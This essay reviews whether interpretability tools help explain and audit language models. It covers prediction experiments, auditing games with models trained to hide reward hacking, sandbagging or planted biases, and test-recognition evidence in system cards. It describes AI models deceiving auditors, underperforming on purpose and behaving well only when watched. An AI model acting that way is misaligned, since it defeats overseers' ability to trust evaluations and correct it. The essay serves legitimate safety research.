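Researchers have no verified algorithm for most behaviour that people want explained. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether interpretability tools are still useful without one. They collected unexpected behaviours, mostly from real conversations, and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a function call returned whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them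 "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers then asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits would substantially change a behaviour. They gave it either the transcript alone or the transcript plus the output of a tool that reads activations. The tools were sparse autoencoders, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a model trained to describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro.

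The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without stating that one caused the other. The tool that describes activations in words gave an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit mattered.

This is evidence against relying on these tools to explain ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't test circuits. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow patching or steering, because an intervention could nearly run the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. None of the tools traced connections between components either. A circuit that linked the names "max" and "min" to the stated range might have helped, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that causal claims may need this kind of access.

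After training on the results of earlier edits, Qwen3-8B got much better at predicting how new edits would change its own behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning patterns in behaviour, and there is no sign that a model benefits from access to its own internals.

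### Behaviour after further training

If developers continue training the flawed adder on sums with chained carries, training might repair the carry component, or it might add a separate route that detects these sums and corrects the answer. The two outcomes could produce the same answers on three-digit sums but different answers on longer ones. The current circuit alone doesn't determine which will happen, because the outcome also depends on the training data and on which weights are easiest to change. Geiger and colleagues say that predicting behaviour after further learning requires understanding how the system learns.

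Small networks provide some encouraging evidence. Nanda and colleagues measured the circuit forming in a network that learned modular addition by rotation, before its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Someone watching those measurements would have had advance notice of the rise. But they designed the measurements after working out the finished network's algorithm, so they were not forecasting an unknown outcome.

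Studies of larger models suggest that predictions about algorithms may stay accurate for longer than predictions about particular heads, since algorithms can persist through training while the components that carry them out change. But these studies mostly cover ordinary training, so they provide little evidence about training meant to change a behaviour, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests.

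### Showing that a behaviour is absent

Finding a circuit for honest answers in a model is almost no evidence that the model lacks a circuit for dishonest ones, because it can contain both. One good example can show that the honest circuit exists. To show that there is no dishonest circuit, researchers would have to rule out every other part of the network on every input the claim covers.

High faithfulness doesn't help much either. Suppose a circuit for honest answers reproduces 95% of a model's behaviour on ordinary questions, and a second circuit makes the model lie only when asked about its own mistakes. The second circuit is inactive on ordinary questions, so the score would be 95% whether or not it existed. The remaining 5% could also include rare lies, since a lie on one prompt in 10,000 would affect only 0.01% of the answers.

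Some mechanisms are easy to rule out because the architecture doesn't allow them. In the language models discussed so far, information can't flow from a later token to an earlier one, so researchers can exclude any circuit that requires such a flow. Proofs can also rule out certain failures in very small networks. Dishonesty is harder to rule out because it doesn't correspond to a particular connection, and many different computations could produce a dishonest answer.

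When researchers search for a behaviour and don't find it, the value of that result depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the behaviour was there. To estimate this likelihood, researchers can hide a behaviour in a model and see whether others find it.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models used in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. Marks and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data led to the discovery.

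This shows that an audit with deep access can succeed, but the successful teams also had the training data, so it's unclear how much they gained from studying the model's internals. One model and four teams are also too few to give a reliable detection rate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder case, a blind game in which a team of auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising, but only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game. The game used ten models and one team of auditors, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the detection rate.

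In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audits many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to disclose the behaviour. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses per audit, and the audit succeeded if one was right.

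The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, which generated varied passages for the model to continue. Tools that used the model's internals did less well overall. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained more strongly against confessing. Steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3% across all models, partly because steering also produced false confessions.

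Results for individual models were more mixed. For one model sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two tools that needed no access to the model's internals reached 15. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoders revealed features related to programming competitions, but the investigator could not work out what they meant. A more capable investigator might have done better.

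These rates show how much a failed search should lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that chance is 10% before the audit, and that audits never raise false alarms. With the best tool on the easiest models, audits succeeded 86.6% of the time, so if such an audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.5%. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2%, so the chance would fall only to about 8%. Auditors of a new model can't know which group it resembles.

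The calculation also favours the investigator, because in *AuditBench* it always made ten guesses and every model had a hidden behaviour. The results therefore don't show how well it could recognise a model without one.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect from activations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves traces of concepts absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt and doesn't stand out.

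### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish system cards to describe how they tested a new model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using interpretability for questions that nobody can settle by checking an answer. These include whether a model recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested, whether it was reasoning about how its answer would be graded, and whether it had negative emotions that it didn't express. Most of the examples include caveats about how far to trust the tools.

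The first of these questions affects what ordinary safety tests show. Suppose a model avoids sabotage in 1,000 simulated tasks, and a feature associated with being tested is active in 300 of them. The other 700 seem better evidence of how the model will behave in real use, but only if the model didn't recognise those tests in some other way, which is again a claim of absence.

Researchers could suppress the feature and repeat the tests. If sabotage became more common, the model's good record may have depended on recognising the tests, though suppressing the feature might also have disrupted something else. If nothing changed, the record might be trustworthy, or the model might still recognise the tests through another route. Developers can more easily use this kind of internal evidence to find a reason to distrust good test results than to show that the results are safe to rely on.

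### Four positions on interpretability and safety

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers need to understand powerful models before relying on them. Training might produce a deceptive model, which could behave well whenever its inputs suggest that someone is watching. He compared the goal to a brain scan and hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most problems by 2027. His argument doesn't depend on today's tools being good, because if a model can recognise tests, running more tests of the same kind adds little, and examining its internals is one of the few alternatives.

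Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to this line of argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agreed that interpretability is useful but doubted that it could give high confidence that a model isn't deceptive, because its methods produce errors and researchers can't easily tell what they have missed. He recommended using it as one safeguard among several, alongside tests of behaviour. The difficulty of proving that a model has no deceptive mechanism strongly supports this view.

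Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that complex systems often can't be reduced to a few parts with simple roles, and that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of what a huge network does. They also pointed to a series of methods that had seemed promising but then disappointed. They preferred to study representations spread across many neurons, which researchers can detect and control without explaining every part. The failed attempt to reverse-engineer how a network recalls athletes' sports fits their argument well.

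Google DeepMind's team, including Nanda, has since begun judging interpretability methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues describe researchers choosing a measurable task on which success would bring them closer to a real goal, then judging a method by its results on that task. This approach is attractive because it tests a method against simpler alternatives. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and produce features with sensible labels without improving a prediction made from the transcript.

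Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task matters only if it depends on something that will still hold elsewhere. They cite probes based on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. The warning is fair, but practical tests can include changed data, as Huang and colleagues' did. Joshi and colleagues also want to know in advance which changes a result should survive, and task performance alone can't establish that.

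The four positions differ partly over how much reliability to expect. Amodei hoped for a test that catches most problems, whereas Nanda thinks developers should plan without one. In the audits so far, tools that use a model's internals added little or nothing on the harder models, which supports Nanda's view. This doesn't refute Amodei's argument, because he is most concerned about models that behave well whenever someone tests them, and prompting alone could reveal many of the planted behaviours in these audits. Barez and colleagues share his concern about relying on behavioural tests, but say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to detect what those tests miss.

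Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that large networks have mechanisms that people can usefully describe, and Amodei disagrees. Huang and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of that doubt, because even partial knowledge of a mechanism improved some predictions. But Huang and colleagues chose tasks with a simple structure. The variables they used are also directions spread across many neurons, so Hendrycks and Hiscott could reasonably count the results as a success for the approach they prefer.

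A better test would be a blind audit of many models, some with no misbehaviour and others whose misbehaviour arose in ordinary training. Organisers would give every team the same training data and randomly choose which teams could also study the model's internals. If those teams found more problems without raising more false alarms, the result would support Amodei's case for studying internals. To address Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, some of those teams would have to trace circuits while others used only probes and steering.
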